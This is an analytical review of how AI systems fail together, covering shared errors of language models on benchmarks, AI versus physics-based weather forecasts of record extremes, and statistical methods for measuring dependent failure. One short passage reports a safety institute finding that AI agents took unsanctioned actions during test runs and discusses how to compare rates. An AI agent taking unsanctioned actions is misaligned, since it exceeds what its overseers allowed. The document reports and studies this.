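| 3 | ✓ ✓ ✗ | ✗ ✓ ✗ |
| 4 | ✗ ✗ ✗ | ✓ ✗ ✗ |

In both cases each model fails on half of the questions, and each pair fails together on a quarter, the rate expected if the models failed independently. In the first case all three models fail on question 4, while in the second at least one model answers each question correctly. But if wrong answers match, a majority vote fails on only one question in the first case and on three in the second.

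Chen measured total failure directly, with a pool of 67 models from 21 families that included the leading ones of mid-2026.

| Test | Models | Questions | Every model wrong | Accuracy of best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 67 | 330 | 17 (5.2%) | 83.6% |
| Hard programming problems | 18 | 63 | 5 (7.9%) | 82.5% |
| Graduate science, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 0 | 84.6% |

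In mathematics, a statistical model fitted to the correlation between pairs of models predicted that all of them would fail on the same 2.1% or so of questions, less than half the actual rate. We would expect this gap if a small group of questions defeats nearly every model. However, Chen's result is based on only 17 questions, and computer programs marked the answers. An earlier marking program misjudged some models so badly that Chen had to mark everything again. If the new one still rejects a correct answer because of how models usually write it, that question would also be counted as one that every model failed.

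The science result changed with the question format. Chen removed the answer options from 79 of the questions, had the models write their own answers and used five language models to mark them. All the models failed on the same ten questions, although at least one model had answered each of the 79 correctly in multiple-choice form. Guessing probably explains part of the difference. If 20 models each pick one of four options at random, there is only a 0.3% chance that all 20 miss. Some questions may also have become unclear without their options. Either way, a multiple-choice test with many models is a poor way to find inputs on which every system fails.

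*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) tested 15 models without internet access on 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly, and the worst answered 57.7% correctly.

When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If this is the share of failing models that picked the most popular wrong option, the chance level is higher than one in three. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would average 67%, and three models would average 63%, both well below the observed figure.

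| Arrangement | Correct | Questions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 90.5% | 29 |
| Majority vote of all 15 models | 84.3% | 48 |
| At least one model right | 98.4% | 5 |

If the 15 models had failed independently, a majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time. Instead, it did worse than the best single model, Gemini. On 43 of the 48 questions that the vote missed, at least one model had the right answer, but more models gave the same wrong answer. A lawyer who checked each answer against the statute could in principle have done much better than either the vote or Gemini, although a few of the correct answers that only one model gave may have been lucky guesses.

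Every model missed the same five questions, and independent failures would almost never have produced even one such question. Manrique and colleagues found that in two cases the correct choice was "both" or "none of the above", which the models tended to avoid in favour of a specific option. One question was about a document that the models hadn't received, another was ambiguous, and the fifth depended on a point that legal scholars dispute. So at most two of the five seem to be mistakes on questions with a clear answer.

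Manrique and colleagues also grouped the models by how often they chose the same option. The strongest models formed one group regardless of developer, and Claude Opus was closer to Gemini than to Claude Sonnet. This isn't evidence of shared mistakes, because accurate models agree whenever they are both right. Gemini and Claude Opus answered 90.5% and 86.9% of the questions correctly, so they had to agree on at least 77% of them.

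Chen's results on voting were similar. Chen tested all 455 possible trios from a group of 15 models. On average, a trio's vote was 10 points less accurate than its best member on the harder test and 2 points less accurate on the easier ones, largely because weaker models outvoted a stronger one. When Chen used models of roughly equal accuracy, votes from three different models were on average 2.7 points more accurate than three answers from the best one.

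### Forecasts of events that nobody could predict

Forecasts let researchers compare the size of models' errors as well as their direction. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three models for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all well behind current ones. Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 across the three pairs and averaged 0.77. Leaving out questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training made little difference.

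Spiro concludes that the three models function as "a single oracle with noise". But good forecasters who know different things would also have strongly correlated errors, because their forecasts are all measured against the same outcome. Suppose an event depends on two unrelated clues, each equally likely to be good or bad, and one forecaster sees only the first clue while another sees only the second.

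| Clue 1 | Clue 2 | Chance of "yes" | First forecast | Second forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Good | Bad | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| Bad | Good | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| Bad | Bad | 10% | 30% | 30% |

Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, so events they give a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Their forecasts are uncorrelated, but their errors have a correlation of 0.81, higher than Spiro's average. The errors are correlated because both forecasts are too low whenever the event happens and too high whenever it doesn't.

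A correlation of 0.77 is therefore possible even if forecasters share no mistakes. The models' other results suggest that their errors had more in common. Their average squared errors were between 0.16 and 0.18, compared with 0.084 for the combined forecast of the Metaculus community. The uncertainty that remained for the community can explain only about half of the models' squared error. If the models' errors had shared only that uncertainty, their correlation would have been roughly 0.5. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes" on average. The rest of the overlap could come from shared misjudgement, or from the models all lacking the same news that the community had.

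With errors of similar size and a correlation of 0.77, averaging the three forecasts would reduce the variance of the error by only about 15%, whatever causes the correlation. If the errors were independent, the reduction would be 67%. To show that the models reason alike, Spiro would need to compare them with people who answered the same questions with the same information, but the paper's range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters comes from earlier research.

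The résumé ratings collected by Kim and colleagues have the same weakness. The researchers defined a model's error as its rating minus a person's rating of the same résumé, so any quirk in the person's judgement affects every model's error. If the models' own errors were independent and varied as much as the person's, the measured correlation between two models would still be 0.5. The regression estimate is about 0.65 for two average models from different developers.

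### Unsanctioned actions by agents

Answers to exam questions may be weak evidence of what AI agents do in situations their developers didn't foresee. There is much less evidence about agents' actions than about exam answers. An August 2026 report by the UK AI Security Institute covers 122 agent runs, in which one developer's model took 17 unsanctioned actions and another's took two.

These counts don't show which model oversteps more often, because that depends on how many runs each had. Suppose no run contained more than one such action. If each model had 61 runs, the rates would be 28% and 3%. If the model with more such actions had 109 runs and the other had 13, both rates would be about 15%.

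Measuring dependence requires running both models on the same situations and recording what each does in each one, preferably over several runs, since an agent may behave differently the second time. The overall rates give only the column totals of the failure matrix, so the number of situations where both models overstepped could be anything from zero to two. With 61 matched situations, chance alone would produce an average overlap of about 0.6. Even a complete overlap, in which the second model overstepped only where the first did, would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

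## AI weather models and record-breaking events

Weather records identify rare events regardless of which systems failed to forecast them. For example, a July day is a rare case if it is hotter than any previous July day recorded at that place. Forecasters also use two very different kinds of system. Physics-based models solve equations for the motion of the atmosphere, while AI models learn from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next.

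In *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025) compared numerical and AI weather models on record-breaking events. *Science Advances* published the study in April 2026 as *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*.

### Heat, cold and wind records

The AI models were GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, along with operational versions of the first two. The physics-based model was HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The records came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that also supplied the AI models' training data.

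For each square of a land grid and each calendar month, the researchers found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and highest wind speed between 1979 and 2017. Any value beyond these in the test years, 2018 and 2020, counted as a record. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. With 244,450 grid squares and two readings a day, about one reading in 1,100 was a heat record and one in 5,400 was a cold record. One heatwave can break records in many neighbouring squares, so there were far fewer separate events than records.

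The main error measure was the root mean square error, the square root of the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. Over all of 2020, every AI model except Pangu-Weather beat HRES on temperature at most lead times (how far ahead a forecast is made), and all of them beat it on wind. On record-breaking events, HRES was more accurate than the AI models at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest at short ones.

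The AI models' forecasts were consistently too cool for heat records, too warm for cold records and too weak for wind records, and the errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. HRES also underestimated heat and wind records, but much less, and its error on cold records hardly grew with the margin. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the AI forecasts have a soft cap near the most extreme values in the training data, whereas physical equations still apply beyond those values.

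### Taking strong cyclones out of the training data

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether missing examples cause the problem by removing examples from the training data of an AI model called FourCastNet. One training set left out every sample with tropical air pressure below 988 hectopascals, which roughly means cyclones of Category 3 to 5, since stronger cyclones have lower pressure. This removed a quarter of the samples, so a control set left out a random quarter but kept the strong cyclones. The team trained five copies of the model on each set, starting from different random weights, and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018–2023.

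In nearly all forecasts of Hurricane Lee (2023) by the copies trained on the full or control data, the storm reached Category 5 strength. In all 255 forecasts by the copies trained without strong cyclones, each from slightly different starting conditions, the storm weakened at first and its pressure stayed above 980 hectopascals for all five days, well short of Category 5. Yet these copies predicted everyday weather and the paths of the storms about as well as the others.

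The five copies failed together because of a gap in their shared training data, and starting from different random weights didn't prevent this. Copies trained on the full data forecast the same storms fairly well, so the storms weren't inherently harder to forecast. But all the copies had the same design, so the experiment doesn't show whether GraphCast and Pangu-Weather would miss the same storms.

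Training on strong cyclones in one region helped the model forecast them in another. When Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from the training data for only the Western Pacific or only the North Atlantic, the model still forecast some Category 5 storms in that region. It forecast three of the 13 Western Pacific storms about as well as it did with the full data. Low-pressure storms outside the tropics didn't help in the same way, probably because different physical processes drive them.

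A July temperature that breaks London's record may be ordinary in Seville, so a local record can still fall within the range of a model's training data. According to *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), GraphCast and another AI model forecast the 2024 Dubai rainfall up to eight days ahead, although it was about twice the regional maximum in the training data. Some of the records that Zhang and colleagues studied may resemble weather from other places in the training data.

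### How much of the error comes from forecasting an average

The AI models in the 2025 comparison each give a single forecast, and training to minimise squared error pushes that forecast towards the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a town's July record is 40°C and tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36, 38, 41 or 43°C. The average is 39.5°C, so a model with the correct odds still doesn't forecast a record, and its forecast is 1.5 degrees too low if the temperature reaches 41°C and 3.5 degrees too low if it reaches 43°C. Every model that forecasts the average will miss both records, even if its training data included hotter days.

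Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues point out in *Beyond the record* (2026) that errors growing with the size of the record are therefore weak evidence of a cap. But averaging doesn't explain why HRES did better. HRES is a single run of a physics-based model, so it gives one possible outcome. If it picked one of the four temperatures at random, its root mean square error on days that reached 41 would be 3.1 degrees, twice the error from forecasting their average. To do better on records, HRES must have had better information, a tendency towards extreme forecasts or an advantage in the data used to check the forecasts.

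The choice of reference data explains some of the temperature result. In most of their comparisons, Zhang and colleagues checked the AI models against ERA5 but checked HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis, its estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison for heat and cold records in ERA5. All three AI models beat HRES when every forecast was checked against ERA5, but HRES won when every forecast was checked against the operational analysis. HRES had also won when Zhang and colleagues compared it with the operational AI models using only the analysis.

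The evidence on wind is stronger. HRES had smaller errors than the AI models on observed wind records whichever data Van Velthoven and colleagues used, so these AI models probably are weak at forecasting extreme wind.

### Whether the models miss the same records

Two models can underestimate records by the same amount on average and still miss different ones. Zhang and colleagues compared the models event by event, noting whether each forecast exceeded the record at each place and time. These yes-or-no results were positively correlated between all the AI models. They conclude that the models tend to make errors on the same events, perhaps because of biases learned from their shared training data.

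However, the researchers measured the correlation between forecasts of records, which is positive even if the models' misses are unrelated. Suppose a million readings include 1,000 records, and two models each catch 500 of them with no false alarms. If they miss records independently, both will catch about 250 of the records and both will miss about 250. Their forecasts then have a correlation of about 0.5, even though one model missing a record doesn't make the other more likely to miss it. To measure shared misses, the researchers would need to count how many records each pair of models missed together.

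Individual miss rates put limits on that number. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, report these rates for 2022, using the same readings for every model and combining forecasts made one to ten days ahead. The last column gives the lowest and highest possible overlap between the three AI models, calculated from their miss rates.

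| Records | HRES misses | GraphCast misses | Aurora misses | Pangu-Weather misses | All three AI models miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 47% | 70% | 73% | 82% | 25–70% |
| Cold | 49% | 70% | 65% | 94% | 29–65% |
| Wind | 62% | 91% | 90% | 96% | 77–90% |

If the three AI models missed records independently, the share missed by all three would be about 42% for heat records, 43% for cold records and 79% for wind records. The actual share could be much higher or lower for heat and cold. For wind, it must be at least 77%, whether or not the misses are related, because the models miss so many records.

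### A physics-based model as the second system

Adding HRES to an AI model is a form of forced diversity. The miss rates also limit how many of GraphCast's missed records either HRES or a second AI model, Aurora, could catch.

| Records that GraphCast missed | Share HRES caught | Share Aurora caught |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | 33–76% | 0–38% |
| Cold | 30–74% | 7–51% |
| Wind | 32–41% | 1–11% |

HRES was certainly the better backup for wind, because its lowest possible share is about three times Aurora's highest possible share. For heat and cold, the two models' ranges overlap.

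GraphCast could catch anywhere from 0% to 64% of the heat records that HRES missed, and the published figures don't show where in this range the true share lies. At the low end, HRES is the better model. It misses only records that GraphCast also misses, so adding GraphCast to HRES would catch no more records. At the high end, the two models' misses overlap as little as their miss rates allow.

In a May 2026 talk, Zhang and colleagues noted that AI models forecast the 2021 North American winter storm well but did worse than HRES on that year's Pacific Northwest heatwave. The relative performance of AI models and HRES seems to vary between events, but two case studies can't show how often one would succeed where the other fails.

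HRES catches more heat records partly because it forecasts more of them. In 2022 it forecast 1.5 times as many as occurred, and 65% of its heat-record forecasts were false alarms, compared with 50% for GraphCast and 29% for Aurora. A forecaster using an AI model could catch more records by warning whenever the model's forecast came close to the record, but this would also cause more false alarms. Biegert and colleagues found that the models provided roughly the same amount of information about extremes and differed mainly in how often they forecast them. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study of 2020 forecasts, adjusted every model's forecasts statistically before comparing them. After this adjustment, GraphCast and Fuxi were more informative than HRES in most settings, including at record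 thresholds.

AI and physics-based forecasts aren't fully independent either. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) explains that leading AI models learn from reconstructions of past weather made with physics-based models, and usually start their forecasts from an estimate of the atmosphere's state made partly with such a model. An error in that estimate can make both kinds of forecast wrong.

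### Forecasts with many possible outcomes

Newer AI models produce an ensemble, a set of forecasts covering the range of possible outcomes. This avoids the problem with averages, because some forecasts can include a record even when most don't. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two of these models, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for 2022. It counted how often a heat record was hotter than every forecast in an ensemble.

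| Ensemble | Records hotter than every member |
|---|---|
| Physics-based | 39–45% |
| Physics-based, statistically corrected | 9–16% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% |

The ranges cover lead times from half a day to five days. A statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's misses to about the level of the AI models. Many of the original misses therefore probably came from forecast temperatures that were too low or too tightly bunched. But at a lead time of three days, the corrected ensemble forecast about 39% more records than occurred, while WeatherNext 2 forecast nearly the right number.

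At each of these lead times, WeatherNext 2 must have covered at least 56% of the records that the uncorrected physics-based ensemble missed. The figures don't show how many of WeatherNext 2's misses the physics-based ensemble covered, which a forecaster would need to know before keeping that ensemble as a backup.

In Brussels during the July 2022 heatwave, the AI ensembles at first forecast temperatures that were too high, while the physics-based ensemble's forecasts were too low at every lead time shown. Combining the forecasts would have helped there, though this is one city in one heatwave.

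The advantage of the AI ensembles was smaller when Wessel and colleagues used weather stations as the reference. About half of station records were hotter than every member of an AI ensemble, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble. The choice of reference also changes which events count as records. ERA5 had 622,799 heat-record readings in 2022 and ECMWF's operational analysis had 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both. A forecast that correctly predicts a record in one dataset can therefore count as a false alarm in the other.

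Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind, including values far beyond the old records. They used a score that penalises both missed records and false alarms. When forecasting two days ahead, all four beat the physics-based ensemble on heat and cold records, and three beat it on wind records.

For heat at least two standard deviations beyond the old record, the AI models scored 55–62% better than the physics-based ensemble. Most of that gain came from fewer false alarms, because the ensemble forecast such heat about eight times as often as it occurred. Only 28 readings were that hot, possibly from a few heatwaves, and on those WeatherNext 2's error was 18% larger than the ensemble's. On the 203 equally extreme cold readings, though, its error in the part of the forecast beyond the threshold was about half the ensemble's.

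There is less evidence about hybrid models, which combine physical equations with learned components. Wessel and colleagues found that one hybrid model, NeuralGCM, beat the physics-based ensemble at most heat thresholds, but its advantage on record-breaking events was not statistically significant. They tested it on air temperature well above the ground, which is easier to forecast than temperature near the surface.

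Another approach is to feed an AI model's global forecast into a physics-based regional model. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* reports that doing this with Pangu-Weather extended useful forecasts of 400 mm of rain from 3 to 8.5 days ahead for the July 2023 floods in North China. This result comes from a single event, and the regional model inherits any large-scale errors in Pangu-Weather's forecast.

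## How to test whether shared failure is concentrated in the tail

The weather researchers could identify a record without looking at any forecast, but they didn't report how often two models missed the same one. Most studies of programs, commercial services and language models did count coincident failures, but they didn't define the tail independently of those failures.

### Two claims about concentration

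The claim that shared failure is concentrated in the tail can mean either of two things. The difficulty claim is that systems fail together mostly on hard inputs. The excess claim is that systems fail together more often than input difficulty explains, and that this excess is larger in the tail.

The difficulty claim is true whenever difficulty varies, as the example with 1% hard inputs showed, so the only open question is how strong the concentration is. Bishop and Strigini (2014), in *Estimating worst case failure dependency with partial knowledge of the difficulty function*, derive a limit from a single number, k, which is the difficulty of the hardest input divided by that of the easiest. If one program fails at an average rate of p, and p is below 2/(k + 1), then

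P(both fail) ≤ p² × (k + 1)² / 4k.

For about 3,000 programs written to solve one simple problem, θ ranged from 0.10 to 0.23, so k was about 2.25. Two of those programs would fail together at most 17% more often than independence predicts, however often each input occurred in use. If k were 100, two programs could fail together up to 26 times as often as independence predicts. If some inputs never cause a failure, k is infinite and the formula gives no limit.

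The excess claim doesn't follow from any of this. Two unconnected programs both fail on an input with probability θ², so a researcher has to find joint failures beyond θ² and then show that the gap is wider in the tail. That takes:

- a failure matrix for the systems in question;
- an estimate of each input's difficulty that doesn't come from those systems' own failures;
- a definition of the tail, by difficulty, rarity or cost, that the researcher fixes beforehand;
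- enough joint failures both inside and outside the tail to compare the two.

### Four measures of one failure matrix

Suppose that systems A, B and C each fail on 100 of 1,000 inputs, as follows.

| Systems that fail | Inputs |
|---|---|
| None | 770 |
| A only | 60 |
| B only | 60 |
| C only | 60 |
| A and B | 10 |
| A and C | 10 |
| B and C | 10 |
| All three | 20 |

A and B fail together on 30 inputs. Four common measures describe the overlap.

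- Ratio to the independence baseline: chance would produce 10 joint failures of A and B, so the ratio is 3.
- Correlation coefficient: (0.03 − 0.1²) / (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.22.
- Probability that B fails, given that A failed: 30/100 = 30%.
- Share of A's failures common to all three systems: 20/100 = 20%.

Failure rates can fall tenfold in different ways. The systems might stay the same while the inputs that cause failures become ten times rarer in use. Or each system's developers might independently fix a random nine in ten of its failures, so that each input becomes a tenth as likely to make that system fail.

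| | Original | Troublesome inputs ten times rarer | Nine in ten failures fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each system fails | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| A and B both fail | 3% | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| Ratio to baseline | 3 | 30 | 3 |
| Correlation | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| B fails, given that A failed | 30% | 30% | 3% |
| Share of A's failures common to all | 20% | 20% | 0.2% |

Neither change adds or removes any link between the systems, but no measure stays the same in both columns. The last two measures use only inputs on which A failed, so they don't depend on how many easy inputs the test includes. The ratio stays the same only when every input becomes easier by the same factor. Popov and colleagues noted that no theory predicts which figure will hold steady as programs improve. One reason, as the table shows, is that the answer depends on what has improved.

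The correlation coefficient changes in both columns, and it also changes under a third view of constant dependence, in which each system has a hidden score for every input and fails when the score passes a cutoff. A correlation of 0.46 between two systems' scores would produce the original 3% of joint failures. If stricter cutoffs reduce each failure rate to 1% and the scores stay equally correlated, the correlation between failures drops from 0.22 to 0.10, while the ratio rises from 3 to 11. Chen shows that confusing the two correlations can greatly change a prediction. Among 67 language models, the correlation averaged 0.53 between failures and 0.78 between hidden scores. Using 0.53 as the correlation between hidden scores would have predicted that all the models fail together on 0.16% of mathematics questions. Using 0.78 predicts 2.1%, and the observed rate was 5.2%.

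When failure rates are high, the ratio can make strong dependence look mild. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports an experiment in which two AI agents running the same model in series failed on 39.4% and 37.2% of 6,000 missions. They failed together on 36.3%, about 2.5 times the 14.6% expected by chance. At these failure rates the ratio could not have exceeded 2.54, and the second agent failed on 92% of the missions on which the first did.

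The ratio is therefore a poor way to compare the tail with everything else. It can't exceed 2 where each system fails half the time, so failures on a tail of hard inputs will nearly always seem less dependent than failures on easy inputs. A gap in percentage points tends to have the opposite bias, as it did with the ambiguous face photographs. It is safest to publish the full count of failure patterns, separately for the tail and the other inputs, so that readers can calculate any measure they need.

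An overall correlation also reveals little about extremes when errors vary in size, as in forecasting. *When Marginals Match but Structure Fails* (2026) compares two artificial joint distributions that have the same correlation setting and the same distribution for each variable, but one produces far more joint extremes. If two normally distributed errors have a correlation of 0.5 and one is among its worst 1%, the other has a 13% chance of being among its own worst 1%. That chance shrinks towards zero at more extreme thresholds. For the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails, it levels off at about 25%.

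### Why "hard" can't mean "the systems failed"

Suppose ten systems each fail on 10% of inputs, their failures are independent, and all inputs are equally hard. A researcher who calls an input hard when at least three systems fail on it will classify 7% of inputs as hard. Those inputs will contain 57% of all pairwise joint failures, and the average system will fail on 32% of them. This apparent concentration comes entirely from sorting inputs by their outcomes.

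The same circularity can hide dependence, because inputs that fall in a blind spot that the systems share look hard. That is why the random forests that Jo and colleagues studied seemed unrelated until the comparison included other kinds of model.

One remedy is to leave out the pair under test. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 language models from six families, pair by pair.

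1. They took the difficulty of a question, d, to be the share of the other 16 models that got it wrong.
2. They estimated how each of the two models' failure rates rises with d, which gives probabilities pᵢ(d) and pⱼ(d).
3. They subtracted pᵢ(d) × pⱼ(d) from 1 if both models failed on the question and from 0 otherwise, then averaged the results over all questions.
4. They simulated many sets of results in which the two models fail independently at those rates, to see how large an average chance alone would produce.

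The dependence was statistically significant. In pairs that scored higher, one model also tended to be too ready to accept the other's wrong answers when acting as judge (correlation about 0.5).

Their main index doesn't test the tail, though, because it gives extra weight to easy questions, where a joint failure is more surprising. To test the excess claim, a researcher would drop the weights and calculate the average separately for hard and easy questions. If all 18 models share a blind spot, the method still counts it as difficulty, and no calculation can correct this.

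Using too few other systems to estimate difficulty causes a different error. Suppose that half of all inputs are easy (θ = 0.2), half are hard (θ = 0.6), and only two other systems are available. The inputs on which exactly one of them fails are 40% easy and 60% hard. If the two systems being tested were unconnected, they would both fail on 23.2% of this group, compared with the 19.4% predicted from their failure rates within it. This false excess shrinks as more systems are used to estimate difficulty.

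People can supply a measure of difficulty from outside the systems. Toups and colleagues used photographs with ten human labels each, and another image collection has about 50 human votes per picture. Response time could add detail where everyone eventually answers correctly, although long questions take longer to read even when they are easy. Human difficulty is only a substitute, because people and machines can find different things hard, as they did on one of the programming-contest problems.

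For conventional software, Bishop and Strigini suggest estimating the difficulty of each kind of input from the amount of code or logic that handles it. In data on 96 industrial controller programs, the number of faults rose roughly in proportion to program size. They warn that developers may take more care over complicated parts, which would weaken the link between size and faults.

Frequency in the training data identifies unusual inputs, which may or may not be hard. This measure works well for weather models, because the training period is public and a researcher can remove every strong cyclone from the data. Developers of commercial language models rarely publish their training text, so researchers have to use rough substitutes, such as how often a subject appears on the public web.

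### Dependence left over after fitting difficulty

Item response models estimate each question's difficulty and each system's skill together. The test for leftover dependence compares the actual results with the fitted model's predictions. Suppose the model gives system A an 80% chance of answering certain questions correctly and system B a 60% chance. On each question, a system's residual is its score, 1 if right and 0 if wrong, minus its predicted chance of being right.

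| Outcome | Residual of A × residual of B | Expected per 100 questions | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | 48 | 54 |
| Only A right | 0.2 × −0.6 = −0.12 | 32 | 26 |
| Only B right | −0.8 × 0.4 = −0.32 | 12 | 6 |
| Both wrong | −0.8 × −0.6 = 0.48 | 8 | 14 |

The products average exactly zero with the expected counts and 0.06 with the observed counts. The 0.06 equals the excess of joint failures (14% minus 8%). Dividing it by the product of the two results' standard deviations, √(0.16 × 0.24), gives a correlation of 0.31. The excess claim depends on how this correlation for questions in the tail compares with the correlation for the rest.

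A positive result can have causes other than a shared misconception. *AI Cartography* (2026), which applies a similar test to pairs of test questions instead of pairs of systems, notes that any trait missing from the statistical model will produce leftover dependence. One of its examples is how well an AI system follows formatting instructions. Two systems that both ignore the required answer format would fail together for that reason alone.

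Researchers can sometimes use a known property of the question instead of a fitted difficulty. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* used the size of the true answer. Fifteen models estimated quantities ranging from very small to extremely large, and all of them gave answers skewed towards about one million, overestimating small quantities and underestimating large ones. Researchers can therefore define the tail as extreme quantities, without looking at the errors.

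The correlation between two models' average errors on a question was 0.83, partly because of a few extreme quantities. It was 0.64–0.67 when calculated in ways that limit the influence of extremes, and 0.60–0.69 after removing the pull towards one million. So the largest shared errors were in the tail, but the models also shared a lot of error on ordinary quantities. The results don't show whether similar training text or something about the questions caused the shared error.

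### Wrong labels and ambiguous questions

Errors in a test's answer key produce false shared failure, because every system that answers those questions correctly is marked wrong. Suppose the key is wrong on 20 of 1,000 questions, and three systems are always marked wrong on those 20 but fail independently on the other 980.

| True failure rate of each system | Real systemic failures | False systemic failures | False share |
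|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.8 | 20 | 72% |
| 5% | 0.12 | 20 | 99% |

As systems improve, their real joint failures disappear but the mistakes in the answer key remain. Among accurate systems, the apparent tail of shared failure can therefore consist almost entirely of mistakes in the key.

ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has been the main dataset for testing this. *Trivial or impossible* (Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, 2021) compared eleven image classifiers chosen to be very different from one another. For 46.0% of the images, at least ten of the eleven were right ("trivial"), and for 11.5%, at least ten were wrong ("impossible"). People asked which of two images would be easier for a network were correct 81% of the time, so the division partly matches human ideas of difficulty.

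When Meding and colleagues removed the trivial and impossible images, many pairs of models no longer agreed more than chance predicts. They concluded that difficulty had caused the earlier agreement. But they chose which images to remove by looking at the models' results, and this lowers agreement by itself. With only two models, this selection would leave only the images on which they disagree. The effect is weaker with eleven models, but the test still can't rule out that models share blind spots as well.

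They also considered label errors a minor cause of the impossible images. Curtis Northcutt and colleagues had estimated that about 6% of ImageNet's test labels were wrong, and had shown that such errors can change the ranking of models. Their software flags an image when a trained model confidently predicts a different label.

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, revisits the question using labels that people later reassigned to all 50,000 test images. Judged against these, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong, rising to 61% among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers got wrong. Another 26% of those images have a correct label but show several labelled objects, so a classifier may have named a different object that was there. Only 204 images have a correct label and a single labelled object that no classifier recognised. They make up 0.4% of the whole set, compared with an apparent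 systemic failure rate of 3.8%.

The images that four models all got wrong are a closer comparison with the impossible images of 2021, because they make up a similar share of the collection (10.8%). Of these, 41% had wrong labels. Label errors were therefore a larger cause than Meding and colleagues thought, but most of the images were still labelled correctly. Some images are also hard even with correct labels. Guo found 444 that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong, even though two separate relabellings agreed that each showed only the labelled object. Thirty-six other models averaged 44% accuracy on them.

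Ambiguity has a similar effect. In a collection of questions about pictures, ten people answered each question and the most common answer became the official one. Fewer than half of the ten gave the official answer on 19% of all the questions, compared with 66% of the questions that six models all got wrong.

Some apparent failures in tests of language models are marking errors. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) sorts apparent failures into errors by the model, errors by the grading program and defects in the problem or its reference solution. A grading program can reject a correct formula because it is written in a different but equivalent form. If several models use that form, they seem to share a failure.

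Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, rechecked questions from fifteen older tests. On most of the tests, bad questions or labels accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures, but some failures were real. Most of the models, which date from January 2025 or earlier, misread a simple sentence about someone who stirs coffee with a pen until "it got full of ink", and said that "it" was the pen instead of the coffee. The team inspected only questions on which at least one model was marked wrong, so they would have missed any wrong answer in the key that all the models also gave.

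*From Small to Large* (2026), a later audit of medical questions, covers 107 that all twelve models missed. On 94 of them, at least eight models gave the same "wrong" answer, and the auditor, itself a language model, rejected the official answer on 59 of those. The auditor did not see the other models' answers, but it may share their misconceptions and so mistake a real shared error for an error in the answer key.

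### Telling a hard question from a wrong key

An item response model can help to find bad labels because skill has opposite effects. More skilled models are more likely to answer a hard question correctly, but less likely to choose an answer that the key wrongly records as correct. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use a model with four numbers for each question:

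P(system matches the key) = c + (u − c) × σ(a × (s − b))

Here s is the system's skill, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the chance of matching the recorded answer changes with skill. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The chance of a match is c for a very weak system and u for a very strong one. Land and Bikel fit each question twice, once with u = 1 and once with u = 0. If u = 0 fits better, strong systems tend not to match the recorded answer, and the question needs checking.

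They applied this to about 21,000 questions and 114 models. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% had wrong labels, although that judgement also came from a language model, which weighed several other models' opinions.

This method can't distinguish a bad label from the kind of failure that matters most here, in which the strongest models all give the same tempting wrong answer, because the results look exactly the same in both cases. The fitted curve also can't help when every model gives the same answer, because there is no variation to fit. Land and Bikel examined such questions separately. Someone who knows the subject has to check systemic failures one by one, though there are usually few of them.

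### How many inputs a test needs

Joint failures in a rare class are rare twice over. If the class makes up a share r of all uses, and both systems fail on a share q of the class, the number of uses needed for a 95% chance of seeing even one joint failure is

n ≈ 3 / (r × q).

Suppose a class of unusual inputs occurs once in 1,000 uses and both systems fail on the same 3% of those inputs. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one joint failure, a researcher would need about 100,000 ordinary uses, but only about 100 inputs taken from the class.

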